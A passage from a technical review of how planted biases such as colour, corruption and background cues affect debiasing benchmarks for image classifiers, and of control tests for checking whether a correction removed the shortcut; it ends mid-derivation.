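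Ordinary training did better on the other three datasets at 0%, with conflicting accuracies of 20 to 22% on Dogs & Cats and Waterbirds and 38% on BFFHQ. Both attributes predict the label perfectly in these training sets, so the data contain no evidence about which one is the target. The conflicting accuracy therefore depends on which attribute the network learns more readily. A network learns almost nothing but colour from Colored MNIST, but it learns a good deal about age as well as gender from BFFHQ's faces. Conflicting accuracy at 0% is thus a simple way to compare the strength of planted cues, although it also depends on the network, and *BiasEdit* uses a different architecture for the digits than for the photographs.

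### The ratio and the number of distinct images

When the conflicting ratio rises from 1% to 5%, the network trains on conflicting images more often and on more distinct ones. Lee and colleagues separated these effects in the batch experiment mentioned earlier by varying both the pool from which they drew conflicting images and the share of such images in each batch. The table gives accuracy on an unbiased test set for all four combinations.

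| Pool of conflicting images | Share of each batch | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from the 5% dataset | 50% | 83.77 | 46.99 |
| from the 1% dataset | 50% | 67.19 | 33.08 |
| from the 5% dataset | 1% | 77.97 | 36.66 |
| from the 1% dataset | 1% | 49.91 | 23.98 |

The larger pool has about 2,400 coloured digits and the smaller one about 490. For digits, using the larger pool added 28 points when 1% of each batch was conflicting and 17 points when half of it was. Raising the share of conflicting images from 1% to 50% added 17 points with the smaller pool and 6 with the larger one. So a fivefold increase in distinct images helped more than a fiftyfold increase in how often the network saw conflicting images.

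In each pass of 55,000 images, a network that draws half of each batch from the small pool of conflicting digits sees each of them about 56 times, but sees each aligned digit only once every two passes. This repetition makes the conflicting digits easy to memorise. If none of them is a scribbled 7, for example, the network may never learn that a 7 can be scribbled.

Ordinary training's score rose from 52.09% to 82.17% as the ratio increased from 1% to 5%. Drawing from the larger pool while keeping the share in each batch at 1% gives 77.97%, so around 26 of those 30 points come with the greater variety of images. For Corrupted CIFAR-10, it is about 11 of 14 points. A 1% ratio in a training set five times as large might therefore behave more like 5% in the original set.

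The evidence that variety matters more than repetition is weaker for photographs, where the larger pool added 13 or 14 points and the larger share added 9 or 10. Lee and colleagues stress the comparison between a large pool shown rarely and a small pool shown often. The large pool scored 11 points higher on digits but less than 4 points higher on photographs. The digit result is noisier, with a standard deviation of 6 points for the large pool.

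A network can score higher than 67.19% with the same small pool. In an ablation at the 1% ratio, Lee and colleagues trained DFA's two encoders with reweighting but without feature swapping, and the network scored 74.03% on Colored MNIST. This is about 7 points better than the result from filling half of each batch with conflicting digits, even though the network had the same few conflicting digits and no colour labels. Filling half the batch may be too aggressive. Feature swapping raised the score to 81.73%, so it accounts for about 8 points of DFA's 30-point gain on this dataset. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, going by the main results, swapping accounts for about 9 points of an 11-point gain, which fits the idea that variety is scarcer in photographs.

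The effect of adding conflicting images also depends on how they are made. *BiasEdit* adds two edited copies of each image to the original training set. On Colored MNIST at a 0% conflicting ratio, this raised the mean of aligned and conflicting accuracy from 50.26% to 93.95%. A random sample of the enlarged set, the same size as the original, still gave 92.70%. Using images generated from text descriptions instead of edited ones gave only 69.05%, and on BFFHQ it lowered the mean from 68.64% to 62.02%. The generated faces often differed from the originals in pose or camera angle.

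### Swapping the target and the bias

Changing the cue while keeping the ratio fixed also changes a benchmark's difficulty. Nam and colleagues' 2020 experiment with swapped roles, described in the first section, is the simplest case, because the images stay the same and only the labels change. They ran it on three datasets in which 99% of the training images were bias-aligned. The table compares unbiased accuracy after training on biased and unbiased data.

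| Dataset | Target | Bias | Biased training | Unbiased training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | colour | digit | 99.97 | 100.00 |
| Colored MNIST | digit | colour | 50.34 | 96.41 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10¹ | corruption | object | 98.34 | 99.62 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10¹ | object | corruption | 22.72 | 80.00 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10² | corruption | object | 98.64 | 99.80 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10² | object | corruption | 21.07 | 79.65 |

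The photographs don't quite fit Nam and colleagues' division of biases into malignant (harmful) and benign (harmless), and it is more accurate to treat malignancy as a matter of degree. When the corruption is the target, the object counts as a benign bias, but accuracy still falls from 99.62% to 98.34%. The loss is only 1.28 points, but the error rate more than quadruples, from 0.38% to 1.66%, and the difference is several times larger than the spread between runs.

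Explaining a malignant bias by saying that it is easier to learn is circular if the only evidence that it is easier is the harm it does. The last column offers independent evidence from unbiased data. A network identifies colours better than digits and corruptions much better than objects, and in each case the attribute with the higher score does the harm when it is the bias. Final accuracy is an imperfect measure of ease because it is not the same as speed of learning. It can also be a poor guide to the size of the effect. The gap between colour and digit is less than 4 points, but the colour bias reduced accuracy by 46 points.

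The asymmetry also depends on having some conflicting images in the training set. Without them, a dataset labelled by digit and one labelled by colour are identical except for the class names. On Colored MNIST, a network trained on either learns the colour rule, so it gets nearly every colour right and nearly every conflicting digit wrong. Including 1% conflicting images lets a network learn about 50% of the digit task when trained on digit labels, and all of the colour task when trained on colour labels.

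Benchmark designers can try this swap with a few extra training runs. If accuracy barely drops when the model is trained to predict the intended target, the planted cue is too hard to learn or the task is too easy, and the benchmark will not separate good debiasing methods from bad ones.

### Colour noise and corruption severity

Nam and colleagues also varied the strength of the cue while keeping the conflicting ratio at 1%. They changed the noise around each digit's colour in Colored MNIST and the severity of the corruption in Corrupted CIFAR-10. They used four levels, and their main results use level 4. The table gives unbiased accuracy.

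| Dataset and method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, ordinary | 50.97 | 50.92 | 49.66 | 50.34 |
| Colored MNIST, LfF | 75.91 | 74.05 | 72.50 | 74.01 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10¹, ordinary | 35.37 | 29.30 | 26.44 | 22.72 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10¹, LfF | 52.12 | 47.19 | 44.12 | 41.37 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10¹, REPAIR | 37.73 | 36.22 | 34.59 | 32.42 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10¹, Group DRO | 49.62 | 44.54 | 38.43 | 32.11 |

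Colour noise made almost no difference to the scores on Colored MNIST. Two colours chosen at random are typically about 0.66 apart on the 0–1 scale, which is 13 times the largest noise level tested, so the colours remain easy to tell apart at every level. To weaken the cue, the colours would have to overlap, as they did in some of Li and Vasconcelos's 2019 experiments. The noise range was therefore too narrow to show whether the strength of a colour cue matters.

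As corruption became more severe, the accuracy of ordinary training fell from 35.37% to 22.72% on the first version of the dataset and from 32.00% to 20.71% on the second. Severity also changed how the methods compare. On the first version, Group DRO was 12 points ahead of REPAIR at level 1, but the two were even at level 4.

Part of this fall is unrelated to bias. Stronger corruption is easier to recognise, but it also hides the object, so even a network that ignored the corruption would do worse. Separating the two effects requires the accuracy of a network trained on unbiased data at each level, and Nam and colleagues report it only for level 4, at 80%. A network of this kind gets roughly 91% on uncorrupted CIFAR-10, so the hidden objects could explain a fall of at most about an eighth. Accuracy under ordinary training fell by more than a third, probably mostly because of the stronger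 shortcut.

Nam and colleagues call the levels "difficulty" of the bias attribute, which can mislead because level 4 has the least colour noise and the strongest corruption, making the cue easiest to learn. They write that a lower difficulty makes a classifier more likely to suffer from the bias, but a few lines later they write that classifiers become more biased as the difficulty increases. Only the second statement matches their numbering. "Cue strength" would be a clearer name for the setting.

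The sizes of these effects are also less certain than the reported precision implies. The first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 has the impossible pair of figures at level 1 mentioned earlier, and the formula linking the three accuracies gives doubtful results at levels 2 and 3. For ordinary training, it implies aligned accuracies of 37% and 69% at those levels, but a network trained on 99% aligned images should score well above 90%. At level 4 it gives a believable 99%. The direction of the effect is reliable, because the conflicting accuracies also fall with severity, from 44.23% to 14.24%.

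### Colour on the digit or on the background

Colouring the background instead of the digit changes the cue but keeps the same link between colour and label. In the 2022 experiments by Li and colleagues, ordinary training gave even lower accuracy on bias-conflicting images with coloured backgrounds than on those with coloured digits, probably because the larger coloured area is an easier cue.

The change affected PGI, a method from 2021, much more than the others. PGI first trains a small network to sort the images into groups on which the classifier seems to behave differently, then penalises differences between the classifier's predictions across these groups. It had the highest "unbiased" accuracy, here the mean of aligned and conflicting accuracy, on coloured digits at the 0.5% and 2% ratios, but the lowest on coloured backgrounds. Li and colleagues suspect that PGI is too sensitive to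 its hyperparameters, such as the weight of the penalty.

Another possible cause is the sorting step. On their dataset with two background colours, Li and colleagues found that PGI's groups matched the aligned and conflicting images 50.6% of the time for one colour and 49.9% for the other, which is no better than chance. If the groups are random, there is no reason to expect the penalty to reduce the bias. They did not report the same check for the single-colour datasets, so either explanation could be right. In either case, a result on coloured digits did not carry over to coloured backgrounds, even though the change is small.

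The network matters even more than the placement. De Moura Matos and colleagues' convolutional network scored 75.1% on Biased MNIST at the 0.5% ratio. Aligned images make up a tenth of that test set, so the network must have got at least 72% of the conflicting images right. Li and colleagues' fully connected network got 2% of them right at the same ratio, also with coloured backgrounds. The two experiments may also differ in colours and training settings, but a gap of 70 points is hard to explain without the architecture. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, which makes strokes easier to learn. So how easy a cue is to learn, compared with the target, depends on both the network and the data. This supports the referee's objection to treating a bias as malignant in itself.

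### Two planted cues

Li and colleagues thought a single bias was an oversimplification, so they built Multi-Color MNIST, which has two background colours. In their main experiment, 1% of the training images conflict with the left colour and 5% with the right, so the left colour is the stronger cue. The table gives test accuracy for each of the four combinations of aligned and conflicting colours.

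| Left colour | Right colour | Ordinary | LfF | DebiAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aligned | aligned | 100.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| aligned | conflicting | 97.1 | 4.7 | 95.6 |
| conflicting | aligned | 27.5 | 98.6 | 76.5 |
| conflicting | conflicting | 5.2 | 5.1 | 16.0 |

Models trained in the ordinary way rely mostly on the left colour. LfF models use it almost not at all and rely on the right colour instead. LfF's biased helper network learns the left colour because it is the stronger cue, so LfF gives high weight to the roughly 600 images in 60,000 that conflict with that colour. About 570 of those have the matching right colour, so the right colour predicts the digit 95% of the time on the most heavily weighted images. Images that conflict only with the right colour get little weight because the helper classifies them easily.

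Li and colleagues confirmed this by using the helper to predict whether each test image was aligned. Its predictions were correct nearly 100% of the time for the left-hand colour and 50% of the time, which is chance, for the right-hand colour. When the researchers made the two cues equally strong, at 5% each, LfF became unstable. In two runs its helper first found the right-hand colour and gradually both, and in the third it found mainly the left-hand colour. The standard deviation of accuracy on images that conflict with only one colour was 26 or 34 points, depending on the colour.

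Images that conflict with both colours are the hardest, and there are very few of them. In the next table, the conflicting ratio for the left colour varies while the ratio for the right stays at 5%. The number of training images is calculated from a total of 60,000, assuming the two colours are independent.

| Left ratio | Training images that conflict with both | Ordinary | LfF | DebiAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
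| 0.5% | 15 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 9.2 |
| 1% | 30 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 16.0 |
| 2% | 60 | 12.4 | 11.5 | 19.4 |
| 5% | 150 | 26.0 | 39.6 | 39.6 |

Even the best of these scores is far below what the same methods achieve with one cue at similar ratios, and at the 0.5% setting none is better than guessing. The network has very few images where both colours mislead from which to learn the digit, although images that conflict with only one colour still help reduce its reliance on that colour.

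Rankings also depend on the number of cues and their relative strength. Shrestha and colleagues made a version of Biased MNIST with seven biases, each aligned in 70% of the images. Li and colleagues note that LfF does best on this version, but on Multi-Color MNIST, where the cues have unequal strength, LfF had the lowest average of all the methods they tested.

De Moura Matos and colleagues added newer methods to the comparison in 2026. Their method of switching off units averaged 60.3% over the four combinations, and 70.6% after fine-tuning, below the 72.0% they list for DebiAN and the 73.1% for VCBA, another debiasing method. They acknowledge that their subnetworks struggle when several biases interact, but point out that their 60.3% beats the 36.4% average of FFW, an earlier method that finds a subnetwork using an unbiased dataset.

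However, FFW's four accuracies are all between 34.6% and 39.9%, so it classifies digits poorly but barely uses either colour. With the weights given earlier for a test set where both colours are independent of the digit, FFW would have the highest accuracy at 36.1%, compared with 35.7% for VCBA, 29.4% for DebiAN and 19.2% for the subnetwork without fine-tuning.

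## Testing whether a correction removed the shortcut

LfF, DFA and DebiAN reduce a bias while a network trains. Other methods search a trained network for whatever encodes the colour. In these methods, a concept is a direction or component in the network's activations (the numbers its hidden units output for an image) that tracks a property people can name, such as redness. A concept-level correction removes or weakens that direction or component, usually without retraining.

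*No Training Wheels* (2025) gives a simple example. It compares images of the same class that have different values of the bias attribute, averages the activations of each set, and takes the difference between the averages as the bias direction. For coloured digits, this could be the mean activation of red 7s minus the mean activation of 7s in other colours. If $\hat r$ is that direction scaled to length one and $h$ is an image's activation vector, the corrected activation is

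$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r.$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the correction deletes the component along $\hat r$ and leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged. This may not remove the shortcut, because the network may also encode colour elsewhere. The direction may also contain some information about the digit's shape, which the correction would delete too.

### Reading the two accuracies before and after

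The test measures the aligned and conflicting accuracy of the original and corrected networks on the same unbiased test set. $\alpha$ and any other settings are chosen on separate images.

Testing the model on the same images before and after the correction makes small changes in accuracy easier to detect. If a correction fixes the predictions for 1,000 of 9,000 bias-conflicting images and makes the predictions for 700 others wrong, bias-conflicting accuracy rises by 3.3 points, with a standard error of about 0.5 points.

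The "before" scores should come from the network being corrected, because a correction can look effective when compared with a weak baseline from another paper. On UrbanCars, a dataset of car images, *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* found that most debiasing methods had lower worst-group accuracy than a plain linear classifier trained on the same frozen features.

| Conflicting accuracy | Aligned accuracy | What the result supports |
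|---|---|---|
| Rises | Stays steady | The network relies less on colour and reads digits at least as well as before. |
| Rises | Falls | The network relies less on colour. It may also read digits less well. |
| Falls | Falls, and a gap remains | The edit damaged digit reading, and the network still uses colour. |
| Falls | Falls further, until the two meet | The gap closed because the network lost most of its ability to classify. |
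| Ends above aligned | Ends below conflicting | The edit went too far, and a matching colour now counts against the right digit. |

A model can keep its accuracy on bias-aligned images and still use the shortcut. On Multi-Color MNIST, Li and colleagues measured 100% accuracy for DebiAN on images aligned with both colour biases, but 16% on images that conflict with both.

When aligned accuracy falls after a correction, some of the loss may be harmless, because the network no longer gets help from the colour. Suppose a network scores 98% on aligned images and 48% on conflicting ones. In a rough model, the network follows colour on a share $s$ of images and reads the digit correctly with probability $d$ on the rest. Then $s$ is the gap between the two scores, 0.50, and $d$ is $0.48/0.50 = 0.96$. If the scores after the correction are 93% and 88%, then $s = 0.05$ and $d = 0.88/0.95 \approx 0.93$.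 Had $d$ stayed at 0.96, aligned accuracy would have been $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.96 = 96.2\%$. So about 2 of the 5 lost points come from relying less on colour, and about 3 come from reading digits less accurately.

Suppose that a different correction to the same network gives 35% bias-aligned accuracy and 33% bias-conflicting accuracy. The gap is 2 points, compared with 5 in the previous example, so this correction would rank higher if a paper reported only the gap. But $d$ has dropped from 0.96 to 0.34, and accuracy on the unbiased test set has dropped from 53% to 33%.

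De Moura Matos and colleagues report a result for FFW on Multi-Color MNIST that is partly of this kind. On images that conflict with both colours, FFW raised accuracy from the ordinary network's 5% to 36%, but on images that match both, it lowered accuracy from 100% to 35%.

The formula for $h'$ multiplies the component along $\hat r$ by $1-\alpha$, so any $\alpha$ above 1 over-corrects by reversing the component's sign. A red 7 then produces activations that point away from red, which makes the answer "7" less likely. Repeated corrections can have the same effect. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model* (2026) suppressed shortcuts in image classifiers over five successive rounds and tracked a score for alignment with the shortcut. The average score started positive for every model and dataset and generally fell with each round. The paper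 reports performance both at the last round before the average crossed zero and after the fifth round, which shows the effect of the extra suppression.

### Control tests

#### An equal edit to an unrelated concept

Deleting any part of a network changes its scores and sometimes improves them. To check that a gain came from removing colour, researchers can make an edit of the same size to something else, such as a direction for stroke thickness or a random direction. If bias-conflicting accuracy rises by a similar amount, the gain did not depend on identifying the colour direction.

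The edits that remove colour and random directions should change the activations by the same amount. In a layer of 100 units, a random direction carries on average 1% of an activation vector's squared length, while the colour direction in a biased network may carry much more. Removing one direction of each kind would then compare a large edit with a small one.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) used this control on language models, which can be swayed by cues in a question. It subtracted a bias direction and then tested the models on the same questions without the cue. Accuracy was 94–98%, compared with 99% after subtracting a random direction at the same strength. The correction therefore slightly reduced accuracy on questions without the cue, which testing only on cued questions would not have shown.

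#### A model trained on unbiased data

Training the same architecture on randomly coloured digits measures how accurately it can classify digits when colour doesn't help. Nam and colleagues' network reached 96.41% this way. A corrected network that scored 88% on both aligned and conflicting images would have no gap between the two, but it would still be more than 8 points below that reference, which you couldn't tell from the two accuracies alone. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) uses a model trained on random colours as its shortcut-free reference.

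You can also apply the correction to the unbiased model. It has no colour shortcut, so any loss of accuracy is a side effect. *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias* (2023) ran a similar check on training methods, using a Colored MNIST training set in which colour and digit were unrelated. Ordinary training scored 97.8%. LfF scored 2.7 points lower, at 95.1%, and the method from Zhao and colleagues that balances aligned and conflicting images scored 1.0 point lower, at 96.8%.

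#### A different colour-to-class map

Conflicting accuracy averages over nine wrong colours for each digit, which can hide a strong remaining link between one colour and one class. Suppose a corrected network still tends to classify green digits as 2, so it gets 10% of green 7s right but 90% of the 7s in the other eight wrong colours. Its conflicting accuracy on 7s is 81%, but it falls to 10% on a test set where every 7 is green. Testing on several colour assignments, each giving every digit a different wrong colour, shows which links remain.

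With only two classes, this control can't detect over-correction. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* trained models on green digits from 0 to 4 and red digits from 5 to 9, then swapped the colours in the test set. Every test image was bias-conflicting, so a model that had learned the reversed colour rule would score 100%, as on BFFHQ.

#### The same digit in another colour

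Recolouring an image and checking whether the prediction changes is a direct test of whether the network uses colour. The share of images whose prediction changes is

$$S = \Pr\big[f(x, \text{red}) \neq f(x, \text{green})\big],$$

where $f$ is the network's answer and $x$ is the handwriting. Aligned and conflicting accuracy can be equal even when $S$ is large. For example, blue might make a network confuse 3s with 8s, while yellow makes it confuse 1s with 7s. If these errors are equally common among aligned and conflicting images, the gap is zero, but colour still changes many answers.

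*Stable but Wrong* (2026) measured $S$ with a small patch that its network had learned to associate with cars. It tested the network on 9,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of other things, with and without the patch. Initially, adding the patch changed 33.5% of the predictions. The correction was further training in which about half of the images showed the patch on correctly labeled things other than cars. $S$ then fell to about 10.1%.

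A matched control was trained on the same images without the patch. Averaged over five runs, $S$ fell 14.6 points more with the patch than in the control, so the control must have reduced $S$ by about 9 points. More than a third of the improvement therefore did not require examples that contradicted the shortcut.

Comparing the network's confidence as well as its answers can detect a weaker influence from the shortcut. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) pairs each image in a balanced test set with a copy in which an image generator has flipped the suspected shortcut, then measures the difference in confidence. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) adds images without the shortcut, which helps show whether the shortcut raises accuracy when it agrees with the class, lowers it when it disagrees, or both.

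Recolouring also gives more specific information than a heat map of the pixels that influenced the answer. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) points out that on MNIST with coloured backgrounds, a heat map would probably show that the background mattered but not that its colour did.

A network that always predicts "7" has an $S$ of zero, so $S$ should be reported with accuracy. *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning* (2023) reports test accuracy and a "counterfactual bias" score on Colored MNIST.

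These controls test only the cue the experimenter changes. LfF stopped using the left colour on Multi-Color MNIST and relied on the right one instead, so a dataset with two cues needs a separate test for each.

### Finding and suppressing colour with gradient probes

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* runs several of these checks on one method, which looks for bias concepts in a trained network. The method needs no colour labels, only an audit set of held-out images with their correct classes.

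For the class 7, the method first collects small crops of images that the network classifies as 7 and records their activations in the last hidden layer. It then breaks these activations down into eight concept vectors that combine only by addition. Some vectors might represent strokes and others a colour.

Next, it uses the images that the network gets wrong. For each one, it calculates how the activations would have to change to make the correct answer more likely, takes one large step in that direction, and checks which concepts switch on or off. If the network has missed a green 7, the step should switch on "red", the colour it expects for a 7. If it has mistaken a red 2 for a 7, the step should switch "red" off. Concepts for the shape of a 7 should change less, because a missed 7 already has the right shape and a red 2 never had it. A concept's bias score is

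$$S_{y,k} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E_{\mathrm{FN}}^{y,k} + E_{\mathrm{FP}}^{y,k}\right).$$

$E_{\mathrm{FN}}$ is the net share of missed images of class $y$ on which the step switches concept $k$ on, and $E_{\mathrm{FP}}$ is the net share of images wrongly assigned to $y$ on which it switches the concept off. If these are 0.7 and 0.6, the score is 0.65. The method treats any concept with a score above 0.55 as a bias concept.

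The paper tests this on a small fully connected network trained on Colored MNIST with 95% aligned images, and on a second network trained on unbiased data. It uses three audit sets: one with the training bias, one with no link between colour and digit, and one with a different colour for each digit. Each experiment has ten runs.

#### Was the direction really colour?

The paper uses cosine similarity to compare each concept vector with a separately estimated colour direction. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In biased networks, the best-matching concept had an average similarity of at least 0.6 at every setting tested, while unbiased networks produced only weak matches. The concepts the score picked out also correlated more strongly with the digits' colours (0.40 to 0.48) than other concepts did (0.14 to 0.26). In unbiased networks,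 the correlation was only 0.03 to 0.04.

The method never found a bias concept for the digit 9, whose colour was grey, possibly because the network treats grey as a default and hardly encodes it. It also flagged one or two concepts on average in the unbiased networks, which had no colour shortcut.

#### Did removing it help?

The method suppresses the concepts by subtracting them from the activations and rescaling the result to the activations' original length. The control removes the same number of randomly chosen concepts. Before suppression, the biased network had an overall accuracy of 76.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 31.2%. The table gives the accuracies after suppression.

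| Audit set | Concepts found | Overall: found concepts removed | Overall: random concepts removed | Worst group: found concepts removed | Worst group: random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bias as training | 4.9 | 76.4 | 72.2 | 23.0 | 11.1 |
| Unbiased | 5.7 | 74.1 | 67.8 | 15.0 | 4.6 |
| Different colours | 2.7 | 76.9 | 74.1 | 30.4 | 19.1 |

Suppression did not improve worst-group accuracy with any audit set, and accuracy dropped more when the method removed more concepts. Removing random concepts was worse every time, but the network did best with no edit, so beating random removal does not show that the correction worked.

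The paper does not report aligned and conflicting accuracy, but the overall accuracy limits how much conflicting accuracy could have improved. The original 76.7% is close to the 77.63% that Nam and colleagues measured on an unbiased test set at the same ratio, so this test set is probably unbiased too, which would make 90% of its images conflicting. Even if aligned accuracy had fallen from 100% to 80% in the best case, conflicting accuracy would have risen by only about 2.4 points.

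The paper calls its error ranges standard errors, but they are probably standard deviations. For one entry, it gives a standard error of 7.0 for ten accuracies that average 4.6%, which is impossible. If the ranges are standard deviations, the drop from 31.2% to 15.0% is nearly four standard errors, and the drop to 23.0% is about two.

In the unbiased networks, where the flagged concepts were false alarms, suppressing them reduced worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%, depending on the audit set.

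Suppression worked better on photographs. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 45.9% to 63.8%, while random removal gave 43.7%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%, while random removal gave 45.4%. Suppression also raised overall accuracy on Waterbirds by 4.3 points, but random removal raised it by 2.7, so worst-group accuracy is much better evidence here that the method found the background.

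The paper attributes the failure on digits to colour and shape being tightly entangled in the network, so deleting colour also deletes information about the digit. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) show how this happens with faces. Beards and neckties often appear together in CelebA, so the directions for the two concepts nearly coincide and an edit to one also affects the other. They adjust the directions, with a penalty for any overlap, until the two are nearly at right angles.

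In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) instead remove the unwanted concept with a projection that preserves the covariance between the activations and the target label. With a heavily biased dataset, much of that covariance comes from the colour, so estimating it on balanced images would be safer.

### Finding an unbiased subnetwork

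A correction can also switch off whole units instead of removing a direction. *Debiasing surgeon* (Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues, 2024) showed that an ordinarily trained network typically contains a less biased subnetwork. Its method, FFW, needs unbiased training data to find this subnetwork. A 2026 method by De Moura Matos and colleagues searches for one using only the biased training set and its colour labels.

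Each unit or filter $i$ gets a number $m_i$, which starts at zero. The unit stays on if $m_i \geq 0$ and switches off if it is negative. Training changes only these numbers and keeps the network's weights fixed. For Biased MNIST, there are 240 of them, compared with 531,210 weights. They minimise

$$J = \mathcal{L}_r + \gamma\, I(\hat b, b).$$

$\mathcal{L}_r$ is the classification loss, weighted so that each combination of digit and colour counts equally. $I(\hat b, b)$ is the mutual information between the true colour $b$ and $\hat b$, the colour predicted by a second classifier from the network's last hidden layer. This classifier keeps training to predict the colour while the $m_i$ are trained to make that harder.

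The table compares the ordinary network with the subnetwork on Biased MNIST. The paper reports only unbiased accuracy, so the last two columns give the largest possible gap between aligned and conflicting accuracy, which would occur if a network classified every aligned image correctly.

| Aligned training images | Ordinary network | Subnetwork | Largest gap, ordinary | Largest gap, subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
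| 99% | 88.9 | 96.1 | 12.3 | 4.3 |
| 99.5% | 75.1 | 92.2 | 27.7 | 8.7 |
| 99.7% | 66.1 | 90.8 | 37.7 | 10.2 |
| 99.9% | 10.0 | 15.7 | 100 | 93.7 |

The ordinary network's actual gap is probably close to the maximum, since such networks get nearly all aligned images right. At the first three ratios, the subnetwork therefore relies much less on colour than the ordinary network does, and it recognises digits well. The researchers used a validation set to choose its final version, but the version from the end of training was at most 2.5 points worse at these ratios.

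As a control, they took the network trained on 99% aligned images and switched off filters either at random or starting with those with the smallest weights. Accuracy fell quickly with random removal and more slowly with removal by weight. Neither method beat the original network on the unbiased test set, so making the network smaller does not explain the gain.

Another experiment at the same ratio removed two parts of the training objective, the term designed to hide colour and the group weighting. Accuracy was 96.1% with both parts, 96.0% without the colour term, 91.1% without the group weighting, and 91.9% with neither. The ordinary network scored 88.9%, so the group weighting accounts for 4 or 5 of the 7 points gained, and the colour term adds almost nothing to accuracy.

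Colour also remains easy to read from the subnetwork. A new classifier was trained to name the colour from the last hidden layer, using images with random colours so that the digit gave no clue. It was right 97.6% of the time on the original network and 82.1% on the subnetwork, while guessing would be right 10% of the time. Judging by the accuracies, colour affects the answers much less than before, although this test alone would suggest that the correction had nearly failed.

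*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), a study of language models, explains that a property can be readable from a network's activations even if the output does not depend on it. Removing the property while the network runs and checking whether the output changes tests for that dependence. The paper computes the activation direction to remove separately for each layer, because the direction rotates from one layer to the next.

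The data used for the search also matters. When FFW searched on the biased training set instead of an unbiased one, its subnetwork scored 80.6%, about 8 points below the uncorrected network.

When 99.9% of the images were aligned, no subnetwork worked well. The ordinary network was at chance level, and even FFW, which uses unbiased data, reached only 19.9%. The original network had probably learned so little about digit shapes that no subset of its units could recognize them. Fine-tuning the subnetwork's weights raised its accuracy from 15.7% to 60.5%, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points over three runs. But fine-tuning lets the network learn digit shapes from the few conflicting images, so the gain comes from new training and is weak evidence about whether switching off units removed the shortcut.

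## How planted biases differ from biases in collected data

In the standard benchmarks, each class has its own colour, corruption or background, so every image carries a cue that points to some class. *Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared this pattern with data collected for other purposes. In COCO, a large set of web photographs, skateboards are associated with men. But most photographs contain no skateboard, and its absence gives almost no clue to the person's gender. COMPAS holds the output of a commercial algorithm that estimates how likely a convicted person is to reoffend. Race and risk level are linked in this data, but some values of the race attribute are much more predictive than others.

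### Magnitude and prevalence

Kuang and colleagues measure bias separately for each value of the bias attribute, which they call a feature. Red is one feature and green is another. The bias magnitude of a feature $a$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the class shares in the whole dataset and the class shares among the examples with that feature:

$$M_a = \mathrm{KL}\big(P(y),\,P(y \mid a)\big) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid a)}.$$

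It is zero when the feature leaves the class shares unchanged, and it grows as they move apart. Bias prevalence is the share of the data that carries a feature whose magnitude exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

$$\mathrm{Prv} = \sum_{a:\,M_a > \theta} P(a).$$

Simpler measures can mislead. If 95% of the comments on a website are harmless, 95% of the comments that mention a given religion will be harmless even when the two are unrelated, so a high $P(y \mid a)$ alone doesn't show a relationship. Nam and colleagues used conditional entropy, which averages over features and so hides the differences between them. Comparing entropies can also miss a reversal. If the classes are split 90/10 overall and 10/90 among the red images, both splits have the same entropy, but their KL divergence is 1.76 (with natural logarithms, as in all the figures below).

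This example of how the two measures work uses an invented set of 1,000 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, with three kinds of background.

| Background | Cats | Dogs | Share of data | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 5 | 95 | 0.10 | 0.830 |
| Grass | 190 | 210 | 0.40 | 0.001 |
| Sofa | 305 | 195 | 0.50 | 0.025 |

For snow, the magnitude is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.05) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.95) = 0.830$. At a threshold of 0.1, only snow counts as biased, so the prevalence is 0.10. At a threshold of 0.02, sofas count too and the prevalence is 0.60. A planted benchmark with two equally common backgrounds, each matching its class 95% of the time, would have a magnitude of 0.830 for each background and a prevalence of 1 at either threshold.

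At the 0.1 threshold, Kuang and colleagues found a bias prevalence of 1 for the existing benchmarks, 0.08 for COCO and 0.15 for COMPAS. Bias magnitudes were also much lower in the collected data.

The magnitude is unreliable for rare features. If a feature never occurs with one of the classes, the formula divides by zero and the magnitude is infinite, even if the dataset has only three examples of that feature. A dataset with dozens of rare values therefore needs smoothing or a minimum count before anyone computes its prevalence.

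### Why high prevalence needs balanced data

Kuang and colleagues also argue that one should expect low prevalence. Suppose 500 of 1,000 photographs show men and the other 500 show women, and 80 of the photographs of men contain a skateboard. The presence of a skateboard is then a strongly biased feature, since it predicts gender perfectly. Of the 920 photographs without a skateboard, 500 show women, so the chance of a woman is 54%, barely above the 50% for the whole set. The absence of a skateboard is almost neutral because only 80 of the 500 men appear with one.

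For two classes and a bias attribute with two values, this can be made exact. Let $p_s$ be the share of data with the first value, let $\rho_+$ be the rise in the probability of its class when that value is present, and let $\rho_-$ be the same rise for the second value and the other class. Then

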